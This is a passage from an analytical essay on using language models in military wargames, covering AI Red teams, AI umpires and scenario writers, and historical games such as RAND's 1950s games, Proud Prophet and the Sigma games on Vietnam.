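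| Red's move | Leader | Navy | Foreign ministry | Weighted score | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest and offer talks | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Block the frigate with patrol ships | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.1 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Fire on the frigate | 9 | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 7 | 0.4 |

Red blocks the frigate with the penalty but opens fire without it, although its goals and institutions are the same. Small changes to the weights matter much less. If Blue fires a warning shot and the rules therefore add 0.1 to the navy's weight, the results become 2.9, 4.8 and 1.3, so Red still blocks the frigate.

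A language model may not calculate this sum. It receives the weights as text in its prompt, and its decision may follow them only loosely. Even so, an instruction to penalize escalation will probably make it more cautious.

### A drilling platform near Svalbard

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute tested whether an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT could play Russia in a wargame. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the Blue team. ChatGPT's prompt gave the most weight to Putin's regime and included an escalation penalty that averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability inside Russia.

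The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored near the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, with an escort from Russia's Northern Fleet. NATO had to decide whether the platform was civilian infrastructure, a commercial venture or a military encroachment. The game had five turns and covered roughly 24 hours, according to the main text of the institute's report, though an appendix gives 24 hours for each turn. In each turn the allies had 30 minutes to reach a majority view. Individual countries could still act without one, but the alliance could not, so Russia could gain by keeping the allies divided.

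When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coastguard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council and immediately banned exports of Arctic crude oil. At the same time, it released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. The response split the allies. Some wanted to keep up the pressure, while others urged restraint because they feared NATO would lose the argument in public.

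ChatGPT also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone", citing the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. The institute praises the model for inventing a legal framework that forced the allies to debate their response, and separately lists the mistaken citation as an inaccuracy. The praise and the criticism may well be about the same move. Governments do make baseless legal claims, so the players could not tell whether ChatGPT was imitating a Russian bluff or had got the law wrong.

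In another move, ChatGPT made a clear mistake by offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. In a NATO trial held the same month, AI playing an entire game by itself also told a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025).

The institute concludes that ChatGPT did well at creating realistic dilemmas like those a human Red team would produce. But no human Red team played the same scenario, so the game can't show how the two compare. A NATO research group ran a different Svalbard game in June 2026, in which the Russian Red team also tried to divide the allies while staying below the threshold of Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause. Small Wars Journal's *One Game Can't Answer the Arctic Question* (2026) describes that game but doesn't say whether AI helped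 Red. The similarity makes ChatGPT's strategy look plausible, but the comparison is loose. A better test would be to give a human team and the model the same briefing, then have Russia experts judge both sets of moves without knowing which was which.

### Too rational a Russia

After the game, the attachés and four outside experts on Russia assessed ChatGPT's play. They recognised its preference for ambiguous, deniable pressure as typical of Russia, but their main criticism was that it was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, did anything disproportionate or emotional, or tried to reach another head of state through a private channel. One expert described Russia's usual approach to escalation as a repeated game of chicken, which ChatGPT hardly played.

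ChatGPT's Russia was also too efficient. Every turn it produced a package of military, diplomatic and economic measures, with no sign of the supply problems, corruption and distorted reports that hamper the real Russian state. Some players said the speed of its responses put them under constant pressure. A real government would need time to coordinate such a package, so players could come to overestimate how fast Russia can act.

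The experts also complained that ChatGPT explained Russia's moves poorly. The prompt asked for a rationale of two or three sentences and a one-line summary of each institution's view, but not for the alternatives the model had rejected. The answers tended to describe what a move would achieve, not why Russia had chosen it. Players struggled to work out what Russia wanted, and sometimes it may have had no particular goal. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which didn't seem to serve any larger aim.

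Real adversaries don't explain themselves to their opponents, so a fuller rationale should go to the gamemaster rather than the players. It might still be unreliable, since League and Dawson warn in War on the Rocks that a model's account of its reasoning can be false. Researchers at Johns Hopkins APL are instead trying software that infers the motives of human and AI players from their actions. It borrows from an AI co-pilot that has to work out what a fighter pilot is trying to do. The software doesn't rely on the model's own account, but the motives it infers are still guesses.

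The institute gives two reasons for ChatGPT's caution: the game penalized escalation, and models trained on a wide range of text tend to produce rational, consensus-style answers. The second reason is hard to reconcile with Panda and Reddie's view that training text makes models too ready to escalate. The penalty is the better explanation because it was a direct instruction to treat escalation as undesirable. Nobody has confirmed this by running the game without the penalty, though researchers could easily give the model the same NATO moves a few dozen times with and without it and compare the responses.

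### Two opposite errors

Playing against an AI opponent can lead players to believe that a rival is more aggressive than it is. Officers could form this belief if Red were played by models that escalate as readily as those in Payne's nuclear tournament. In a later crisis, those officers might mistake a military exercise for preparations to attack, or dismiss a genuine offer of talks as a trick.

The Arctic game could lead officers to make the opposite error and expect a rival always to escalate in small, manageable steps. After seeing the simulated Russia answer a boarding with a protest and an export ban, they may conclude that boarding a Russian platform is fairly safe. Russia's real leaders might respond with far more force, especially if they felt humiliated.

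Some players also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to add pressure whatever NATO did. The prompt contained rules for adapting to events, such as adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight after a NATO attack, but these changes were too small to alter its behaviour much. A player could therefore learn that Russia won't ease off in return for restraint, as well as that firmness has few bad consequences, and both lessons encourage pushing harder.

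Designers can make an AI opponent too cautious or too aggressive by changing the prompt. The institute's escalation penalty made Russia cautious, while in League and Dawson's experiment, Red went to nuclear war once it had orders to settle a dispute on its own terms. To choose the right level of aggression, designers would need to know how the real adversary would behave, which may be what the game's sponsor hoped to learn.

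Human Red teams have the same problem, since Americans who play China rely on their own ideas about China. Mather, who works on wargaming at the Johns Hopkins laboratory, told SIGNAL Media that it is much harder to find out whether a language model can replicate an adversary than whether it can replicate Americans playing one. A model that replicated the American players would reproduce their mistakes too. It could also spread those mistakes further, because a college that uses one model and one prompt for every class will teach all its students the same ones, while different human teams make different ones.

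The National Security Institute recommends giving the model a profile of the leader, including his tolerance for risk and personal triggers, and making its behaviour change much more after events such as a humiliation. This would probably make Red less predictable. It would also build the experts' theory of Putin into the model's instructions, and if that theory is wrong, players will practise against the wrong adversary.

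A model prompted in Russian might play Russia differently from one prompted in English. League and Dawson cite research in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that models give answers friendlier to the government of a country with tight press control when users write in that country's language. League and Dawson stress that the research did not test strategic decisions.

Panda and Reddie would rather keep people in charge of Red and use AI to help them think through the adversary's likely responses. A human player then chooses the move and can defend it in the debrief. The AI could still narrow the options Red considers, as an adviser can for Blue.

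### When the rival's AI is a mystery

A rival's AI can affect a wargame even if the game itself is run without AI, because players have to decide what the other side's reliance on AI means. Many already have an opinion. In a survey of national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 54 per cent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

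In early 2023, CSIS researchers tested whether it matters how much players know about a rival's AI. Their game, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, had 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players acted as Green, a nuclear power with a treaty ally, Orange. Purple, a rival nuclear power, had a maritime dispute with Orange. The players didn't know that the researchers had scripted Purple to escalate each round, whatever Green did.

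The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew how capable Purple's AI was. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how capable it was or how Purple used it. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the last round, Purple attacked Green's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

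Players who knew about Purple's AI and players who didn't responded to the first round in much the same way. The two groups also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. The only significant difference came in the last round, when players who knew about the AI chose limited strikes and the others chose a stronger conventional response. Those who chose the stronger response argued that Green should "escalate to de-escalate", and hoped that using more force would make up for what they didn't know.

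States have good reasons to hide what their military AI can do, but if this result holds up, secrecy could be dangerous because a rival left guessing may hit harder. The evidence is weak, though. CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups. Even if what players knew about the AI had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one significant result about 26 per cent of the time. Also, the group that knew about Purple's AI knew that the two sides were evenly matched. The other group may have hit harder because it feared that Purple was ahead, not because of the uncertainty itself.

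The results that showed no difference are weak evidence too. With 14 or 15 people in each group, a standard test would detect a moderate difference (half a standard deviation) only about a quarter of the time. Some of the gaps the researchers found were large. In the first round, mid-level moves meant to probe Purple made up 60 per cent of the choices in the group that didn't know, compared with 36 per cent in the group that did. CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but the game could not have shown this because Purple had AI in both versions. CSIS lists a comparison with a rival without AI among the improvements it would like to see.

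The players' discussions are more informative than the statistics. Both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple, but worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake it for preparations to attack. Some players feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with outdated information, so it would give Purple's leaders worse advice. In the last round, players who knew about the AI talked about sending signals to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders. An algorithm can misread a signal, as a human commander can, but a diplomat can telephone the commander to explain it.

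### Accidents and automated threats

*Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with American national security experts, one about AI on their own side and one about a rival's. In the first, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This fits the later finding that Israeli military personnel preferred human intelligence when approving strikes. This caution could prevent a war based on a false report but also delay a response to a real attack.

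In the second experiment's scenario, an accident with a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved. This may seem surprising, because a malfunction is weaker evidence of a government's intentions than an officer's decision to fire. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that practitioners are less forgiving of mistakes by AI than of similar mistakes by people. The experts may have blamed the rival's leaders for deploying a weapon they could not control.

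In the strait scenario, this could mean that Blue's cabinet gets angrier about a collision if it learns that software was steering the Red patrol ship, even though nobody on Red's side chose to hit the frigate. Red's government might admit the malfunction to calm Blue down and anger it further instead. But the experts answered a survey individually, before ChatGPT existed, and a cabinet that can question Red's ambassador might react differently.

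AI-driven attacks also made participants hesitate in Whyte's simulations, according to the VCU Wilder School. Those participants faced an attack they didn't fully understand, whereas Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts already knew what had happened and who was responsible. People may hold back while they are unsure about an AI's attack, then punish the rival more severely once they can assign blame. No experiment has yet followed the same players through both stages.

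A government could try to exploit this kind of uncertainty. It is hard to make a convincing threat of nuclear war against another nuclear power, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Schelling compared such a contest to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) argues that a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the computer won't hold back over the consequences unless programmed to.

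A survey of 800 British adults used a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI launches automatically if Russia's sensors detect the intervention. People who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. They were also more likely to strongly oppose intervening that way (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent).

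Schwartz and Horowitz then surveyed 117 British members of parliament, using milder wording that no longer said a computer would make the final decision. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) reports that automation made the MPs nine percentage points more likely to support backing down, a net change of only about ten people. On average, the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, although added believability was supposed to be the reason automation worked. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates and that this uncertainty made some of them more cautious.

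Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real cabinet would rarely be so certain. Governments are unlikely to let outsiders inspect their launch software, and if automated threats work, they have a reason to bluff about having such a system. When a wargame presents a rival's automation as a fact, players do not have to work out whether to believe it, which is the hardest part of the decision.

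## AI as umpire, scenario writer and analyst

Players can ignore an adviser and try to outwit a Red team, but they must accept the umpire's rulings. If the umpire says that Blue's missile hit the wrong ship, then in the game it did. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) called umpires "dominant players" and thought it a mistake to treat them as impartial controllers. He blamed that mistake for much of the trouble games have with new problems, such as a regional nuclear war, that nobody has much experience with or data on.

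Rulings also affect later choices, because players learn from them which moves work. An adviser who says that a show of force will work is only making a forecast, but once the umpire rules that it worked, the players have seen it happen in the game.

### What a limited strike seems to be worth

Suppose Blue's cabinet considers a limited strike on the base Red's patrol ships sail from. The players value the result at +10 if Red backs down and −40 if it retaliates, compared with 0 for doing nothing. If p is the chance that Red backs down, the strike is worth 10p − 40(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to 50p − 40. The strike is better than doing nothing only if p is above 80 per cent.

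If the umpire's earlier rulings lead players to expect Red to back down 85 per cent of the time, the strike is worth +2.5 and looks attractive. At 60 per cent, it is worth −10 and looks like a bad bet, even though the players have the same goals and are equally cautious.

Umpires rarely state how likely an opponent is to back down, so players infer it from a handful of rulings. Even an accurate umpire can mislead them by chance. If Red backs down after 60 per cent of strikes, about 22 per cent of cabinets that try three strikes will see it back down every time. A consistently biased umpire does more harm, because it pushes every cabinet in the same direction.

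Even when a separate Red team decides whether to retaliate, the umpire decides how much damage the retaliation does. If its rulings halve the loss from retaliation, from −40 to −20, the strike is worthwhile whenever the chance that Red backs down is above 67 per cent.

### How a language model rules on a move

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* introduced Snow Globe, an early system with an AI umpire for free-form games. Snow Globe keeps a record of the game as a list of text entries. Each turn, the players, who may be people or language models, read the record and respond with their plans, without seeing each other's. The system then sends all the plans to the language model acting as umpire, with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month." It adds the model's story to the record, and the next turn starts from there.

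In this process, whether a plan works depends on the story the model writes, and the same plans can produce a different story on another run. No step involves rolling dice or estimating a plan's chance of success.

Real crises also include events that no leader ordered. To produce such events, Hogan and Brennen added "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt. In their sample game, two invented nuclear powers, Azuristan and Crimsonia, quarrel over a province of Azuristan that has declared independence. Both leaders have instructions to avoid war at all costs, and both propose talks. The ruling mostly restates their plans as if they had carried them out. It then adds that several of the province's leaders have defected to Azuristan and that ethnic tensions are rising elsewhere in both countries. A human umpire might have invented something similar, but the defections help Azuristan, and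 Crimsonia has no rule to cite in objecting.

Hogan and Brennen report that the umpire commonly repeats itself from turn to turn and departs from the players' plans, usually by inventing new ones for them. Departing from plans could be serious in a crisis game, because a ruling might credit Blue with an attack it never ordered. Better models may do this less often, but this kind of umpire still has to invent consequences, so designers can't simply forbid invention.

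In the sample game, it is also hard to separate the umpire's influence from the players'. Hogan and Brennen ran it 20 times with each of three pairs of AI leaders. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run with two doves, 4 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks. They take this as a sign that the leaders' characters matter, which seems right. But the counts don't show whether a leader started each war or the umpire wrote it into the story, and the umpire may well have written the one war between two doves. The same doubt applies to the escalation that Rivera and colleagues measured. GPT-3.5 summarized each day's consequences in all their games, whichever model played the nations, so any slant in those summaries would have reached every model they tested.

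People are more involved in the rulings at the US Army War College, where students play a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. According to War Room, the faculty discuss each turn, then ask a language model to compare the two sides' plans and recommend an outcome. In the first trials they gave the model no criteria for success, so it generated its own: how a plan balanced risk against decisiveness, how well it combined land, sea, air and other forces, and how it involved allies. The faculty noticed that these criteria roughly matched the curriculum, as would be expected, since they had loaded the course material and instructed the model to prioritize it. Students could learn from such rulings that a plan succeeds when it resembles the course material, whether or not it would work against China. For large battles, the faculty decided the result themselves and used the model only to estimate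 losses.

An AI umpire that judges written plans may also favour the better-written one. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) describes a test for this in a role-playing game, where the umpire decides whether an action needs a dice roll or succeeds automatically. The test changes how an action is worded but not the action itself, and the model fails if persuasive wording makes it depart from the human ruling. A war college could test its AI umpire the same way with military plans.

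### Giving the umpire rules

On November 28, 2025, the NATO Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tested AI in several roles in a game called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*. The first of three phases was the AI-only game mentioned earlier, which produced a coherent story but had critical procedural errors. In the second phase, people played with an AI that helped adjudicate, explained the rules and interpreted what players were trying to do. It taught the rules well but applied them less accurately. For the third phase, the designers gave it the rules in structured formats instead of ordinary prose. It then followed them much better and gave clearer rulings.

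This suggests that some of the errors came from how the designers presented the rules, which they can fix. But the centre's announcement contains no figures, and if the same people took part in both later phases, practice may explain some of the improvement. The mixture of good stories and bad procedure is a particular problem because players would notice a story that made no sense but can easily miss a broken rule inside a good one. The rules themselves can also be wrong, even when the umpire follows them perfectly.

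Sixteen days earlier, the US Army's staff college had tried an even more structured AI umpire, described in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026). The faculty gave it the scenario, military doctrine and tables of missile hit probabilities, and officers entered their orders in a fixed format. Two groups of 16 played nine turns between them in under three hours, while groups without AI managed one or two each. On the sixth turn, the umpire flagged a fuel shortage that the planners had missed.

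The officers also had to correct the AI repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality because the AI had underestimated the size of enemy missile salvos, revised optimistic estimates of losses, and stopped supply units from moving without orders. Earlier versions with less structure had shown "unacceptable Blue bias". An umpire that underrates enemy missiles makes retaliation look less damaging than it would be, so a strike seems worthwhile even at lower odds of success. The officers caught these errors, but they spent only 60 to 90 seconds checking each ruling, and a ruling of 1,000 words takes about four minutes to read. Instructors and students who took part wrote the article, and they want AI-enabled games to become the default at the college, so their account is more convincing on the AI's errors than on its benefits.

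### The same move, judged twice

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how often an AI umpire contradicts itself. The test used 378 moves from nine scripted games about an incident in which AI agents broke into a company's servers. For each move, the player states the odds of success, the umpire turns them into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept every die roll the same, so any change in the outcome came from the umpire.

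In one case, a player claims a move has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the die shows 10. The written rules set the target at 9 and add 2 to the roll for the strength of the player's arguments, so the move succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, using its own judgement, sets the target at 12 and adds nothing, so the move fails.

| How the umpire sets the target | Outcomes that changed when the umpire ruled again |
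|---|---|
| Written rules only | 0% (by design) |
| Claude Opus 5 adjusts the rules' target | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro adjusts the rules' target | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro uses its own judgement | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 uses its own judgement | 15.9% |

Without rules to start from, each model reversed about one outcome in seven. Replacing one model with the other changed 17.5 per cent of outcomes, only about three percentage points more than the models' inconsistency would produce. At least for these two models, consistency depends more on the designer's method than on which company's model is used.

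The instability is easy to overlook because the changes mostly cancel out. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the results that the written rules gave, but the number of successful moves only rose from 271 to 279. Conclusions that depended on a few rulings were much less stable. One original finding, that a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. This happened in six of the nine games under the written rules and in all nine under the panel, and the count changed whenever Epstein reran one of the single umpires. Another finding, which depended on 190 rulings, barely changed.

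The outcome of a professional wargame that runs once may depend on only one or two rulings. If each ruling has a 15 per cent chance of going the other way on a second run, the chance that at least one of two would change is 28 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the 15 per cent figure comes from a game that wasn't about war, and the umpires saw less of the game than a human umpire normally would.

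The models' answers gave no useful warning about which rulings were fragile. The panel's members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The level of disagreement between them didn't help either, since outcomes were about as likely to change when the four umpires' rulings were close together as when they were far apart.

Players in these games estimated their own chances of success at 59 per cent on average. Their chances were 74 per cent under the written rules and between 67 and 77 per cent according to the AI umpires, so the higher estimates weren't unique to AI. A gap of that size could still matter to Blue's cabinet, because a strike that is worthwhile only with at least a 67 per cent chance of success would be justified at 74 per cent but not at 59.

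### False precision and human bias

*Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025), written by practitioners at the US Naval War College, warns about using software to umpire wargames. Players can hear and dispute a human umpire's reasons for deciding whether an aircraft carrier survives a missile salvo, but people often accept a software result because it looks precise, even though the data behind it are incomplete and speculative. Players may then try to "beat the machine" instead of thinking about the enemy, and commanders may change real war plans to defeat an adversary that exists only in the software.

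In one sample estimate, the staff college's AI umpire put Blue's losses at 25 per cent of its surface ships per engagement, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. If the standard deviation comes from the missile tables, it understates the uncertainty, because it covers only luck within the assumed hit rates and not the chance that those rates are wrong.

Compton and colleagues write mainly about combat models and simulations, and argue from experience rather than an experiment. They accept some uses of the technology, such as running likely engagements before a game so that human umpires can look up a range of results.

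Their picture of the human umpire is rather flattering. Downes-Martin was writing about human umpires long before ChatGPT. Epstein cites CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), a study of how professional games fail, on the "hand wave", in which umpires break their own game's rules because they have lost track of their assumptions. When Prussian officers replaced tables with the umpire's judgement, some complained that nobody present knew how to run the game properly.

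In War on the Rocks, League and Dawson argue that AI should be measured against human play, not perfection. That is fair, but nobody can yet say how AI umpires compare with human ones, because Epstein had no human umpires rule on the same moves. An AI umpire's bias, like an AI Red team's, could also affect every class. The Army War College wants its game to work for 400 students in 24 seminars. If one model judged them all, comparing the seminars' results wouldn't reveal its bias.

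### Two games at RAND

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) compares two games that people played in the mid-1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. This Cold War history often appears in arguments about automated wargames, and the article has been cited for two claims it doesn't support. Rivera and colleagues cite it as finding that games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use, and Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) repeats the claim. Lamparth and colleagues cite it as a case in which computer models replaced human players.

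RAND's mathematicians designed the first game. Its players jointly managed 19 countries with simplified economies, using pegboards and chips, and could see one another's boards. A table in the rules set the losses from a hydrogen bomb attack, such as 50 per cent of a country's capital and 30 per cent of its population. Play led to nuclear war several times. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied both.

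RAND's social scientists thought this absurd and built their own game, which they played four times in 1955 and 1956. Regional specialists wrote free-form moves and submitted them secretly to referees. Three senior diplomats joined them in the last round. A "Committee on Nature" added events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. Nobody used a nuclear weapon. One participant wrote that players felt a "crushing responsibility" and became more cautious than they had been in their publications.

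Emery argues that the realism of the second game engaged the players' emotions and so restrained them. That's a reasonable reading, but the games also differed in their players, rules, secrecy and length, so comparing them can't establish it. Emery concedes that it isn't certain why the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so readily, and RAND no longer had a machine that could play the recordings. The difference in players may matter a great deal. Players used nuclear weapons in only 2 of 26 later games at MIT that followed the social scientists' model, and Reid Pauly, who studied those games, found that elite players were more reluctant than others to use them. The referees in the social scientists' game could also reject moves they considered unrealistic, which may have discouraged a sudden nuclear attack.

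Heavy computer automation can't explain the difference, because RAND didn't have computer-based games until later. The confusion may come from the mathematician Olaf Helmer, who described a human player in the first game as "something like an analogue computer".

If Emery is right about realism, an AI umpire that describes a burning ship and its missing crew might make players more careful, because its rulings are closer to the social scientists' game. The staff college's loss tables are closer to the mathematicians' game. But neither RAND game can show whether vivid rulings by an AI would restrain anyone.

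### Writing the crisis and the report

An umpire influences the outcome of a move, but the scenario's writer decides which problem the players face. Snow Globe can turn a short prompt into a full scenario, choose the main characters and write events to introduce later. If asked for a crisis in a strait, a model might write a boarding, a collision or a seized crew. Players would then practise responding to provocations but not to offers.

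The scenario also determines whether the crisis has a way out. If the briefing for Blue's cabinet mentions a neutral state that both sides trust to inspect cargo, somebody will probably suggest asking it to do so. If the model leaves that state out, the players may never think of it. Scenarios can have large consequences outside games too. *Politically unthinkable* argues that nuclear war plans, deployments and weapons purchases all depend on scenarios of nuclear use, and that these scenarios neglect the political difficulty of crossing the nuclear threshold. A model that learned from them might neglect it too.

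An AI scenario writer could plausibly push human players towards escalation, but this has been little tested. The nearest evidence is League and Dawson's informal test, in which AI players went to nuclear war after a single change to Red's goals. However, that test had no human players, and the researchers made the change deliberately.

Compton and colleagues would welcome AI that sorts notes, surveys, orders and debriefs, work that analysts now do largely by hand. Snow Globe can answer questions about a finished game from its record. Analysts can check some answers against that record, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer, but questions such as what lesson to draw from the game require the model to judge what was important.

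Downes-Martin's second explanation for failed games was that designers treat the players' decisions as the main output. According to Epstein, he thought the reasoning behind those decisions was more worth keeping. An AI summary could easily make this problem worse, because decisions are short and clear while the reasons for them are scattered through hours of talk. A summary of the social scientists' game could correctly report that no side used nuclear weapons but leave out the sense of responsibility that Emery considers the most important result.

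Suppose one of Blue's players in the strait game says in the debrief, "I backed the frigate because I assumed Red would telephone before doing anything." The remark is important because it implies that the show of force was safe only if a particular channel stayed open. A model that looks for common themes may omit it because only one person said it, and report that the team supported the frigate. An analyst would then find the remark only by reading the transcript.

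## How lessons from wargames reach real decisions

A remark missing from a debrief does harm only if someone later acts on the report, perhaps a planner who never saw the game but allocates money based on its conclusions. Games also influence decisions without a report. A minister who played in one may remember it in a crisis years later, and an officer may bring habits from staff college to a headquarters, including trusting a particular piece of software.

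Officers probably get more experience with wargames than the politicians they serve. In *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, Anderson (2022) writes that the US Defense Department runs many wargames, which help develop military leaders and staff but are often narrow. He argues that simulations of crisis decisions are important because senior civilians need to learn more about managing a nuclear crisis. One defense secretary played such a game in 1983, and it became a standard example of a wargame that changed policy.

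### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon began Proud Prophet, a secret game about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union, which ran around the clock for 12 days spread over seven weeks. The idea came from Thomas Schelling, who wanted to test American war plans under the stress of a crisis. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, agreed to take part. He worried that players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, and that a leak would reveal the game to the Soviets, so he and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final decisions through stand-ins. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department took part, and Schelling led the umpires.

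War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, a 2026 article by Frank Jones, describes how the war in the game escalated. The Soviet side released a biological agent in Bonn, attacked West Germany and used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases. When the front began to break, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet side replied in kind. Both sides then fired larger nuclear weapons at ports and bridges across Europe, and then strategic weapons at military targets. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Weinberger followed NATO's doctrine through all three of its stages, from direct defence to deliberate escalation to a general nuclear response, and half a billion people died in the game.

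American planners had assumed that a few limited nuclear strikes would persuade the Soviets to accept a ceasefire. In the game, the strikes led to massive retaliation. Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, writes that Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic concepts irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do, and discarded them. They rejected the early use of nuclear weapons and "launch on warning", which means firing missiles as soon as sensors report an attack. The European Leadership Network commentary on AI and nuclear danger credits the game with helping to shift US policy away from the idea that leaders can control nuclear escalation.

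The evidence for that shift is thin. Jones relies mainly on Bracken and on Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger. Both knew the game first-hand, but both also have a reason to think it mattered. The Pentagon has declassified the after-action report but blacked out much of it, including the findings and their real-world implications. It is hard to find an independent test of the claim, which would need a war plan, budget or memo that changed after the game and cited it.

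The timing also raises doubts about Proud Prophet's influence. In April 1982, more than a year before the game, President Reagan said in a radio address that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The game may well have changed Weinberger's beliefs or strengthened a doubt he already had, but NATO kept the doctrine he had followed, including its stage of deliberate escalation, as its official strategy until 1991.

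Americans also played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, so Weinberger learned how those experts expected Moscow to respond. They may have been right, but the game couldn't confirm it. This weakens Jones's reading of the Soviet response as a sign that the American players misunderstood Soviet doctrine. The failure of the hotline is better evidence. If Americans misread one another's signals in a game, real adversaries with different languages and training would probably find it even harder to understand each other.

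### The Sigma games on Vietnam

Nineteen years before Proud Prophet, some of the most senior officials in Washington played wargames about Vietnam that warned of failure, but the warning did not stop the war. These were the Sigma games, which the Pentagon ran from 1962 to 1967. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the scenarios, rules and players changed, but in every game American bombing failed to break North Vietnam and the war dragged on. In 1962, Red's players said they had aimed to win even if it took years, while Blue seemed to aim only to avoid losing. In 1964 the director of one game judged that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment the South could inflict by air and commando raids.

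The players were very close to the real decisions. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force took part. General Earle Wheeler led the team that played North Vietnam in a game in late summer 1964, according to *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985).

The games persuaded some of these people. John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing and escalation. In 1964 Ball asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, why the government was considering air attacks on the North when a recent wargame had shown that they would not work. But a more vocal group rejected the results. LeMay, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, criticised the games as useless and biased. One complaint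 was that the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they put human emotions above rational calculations of damage.

Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson. Kempster blamed Johnson and other leaders for ignoring them, but Johnson may never have seen them. Bundy, however, played and still wasn't convinced. Taking part in a game evidently doesn't guarantee that a leader will accept its lesson, especially when it contradicts a policy the leader supports.

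The critics' objections look weaker now than they did in 1964. That April's game lasted four days and had two moves and three teams of about 15 people, according to the archive record for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964). An official could reasonably have asked whether the umpires had assumed that bombing would fail. The Hoover Institution also credits the Sigma games with predicting the dates on which the bombing campaign began and the Marines landed at Da Nang, which must have involved some luck. People still discuss these games because the war went as badly as the players feared. Games that warned of disasters that never came are easier to forget, so we can't infer much from one famous success about how often such warnings are right.

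### Millennium Challenge 2002

A game's sponsor can also change its lesson during play. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise ordered by Congress, the US Joint Forces Command tested ideas for fast, high-technology war. The exercise involved 13,500 service members, some in simulations and some in live manoeuvres. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reconstructed it from the command's report and interviews with most of the senior officials.

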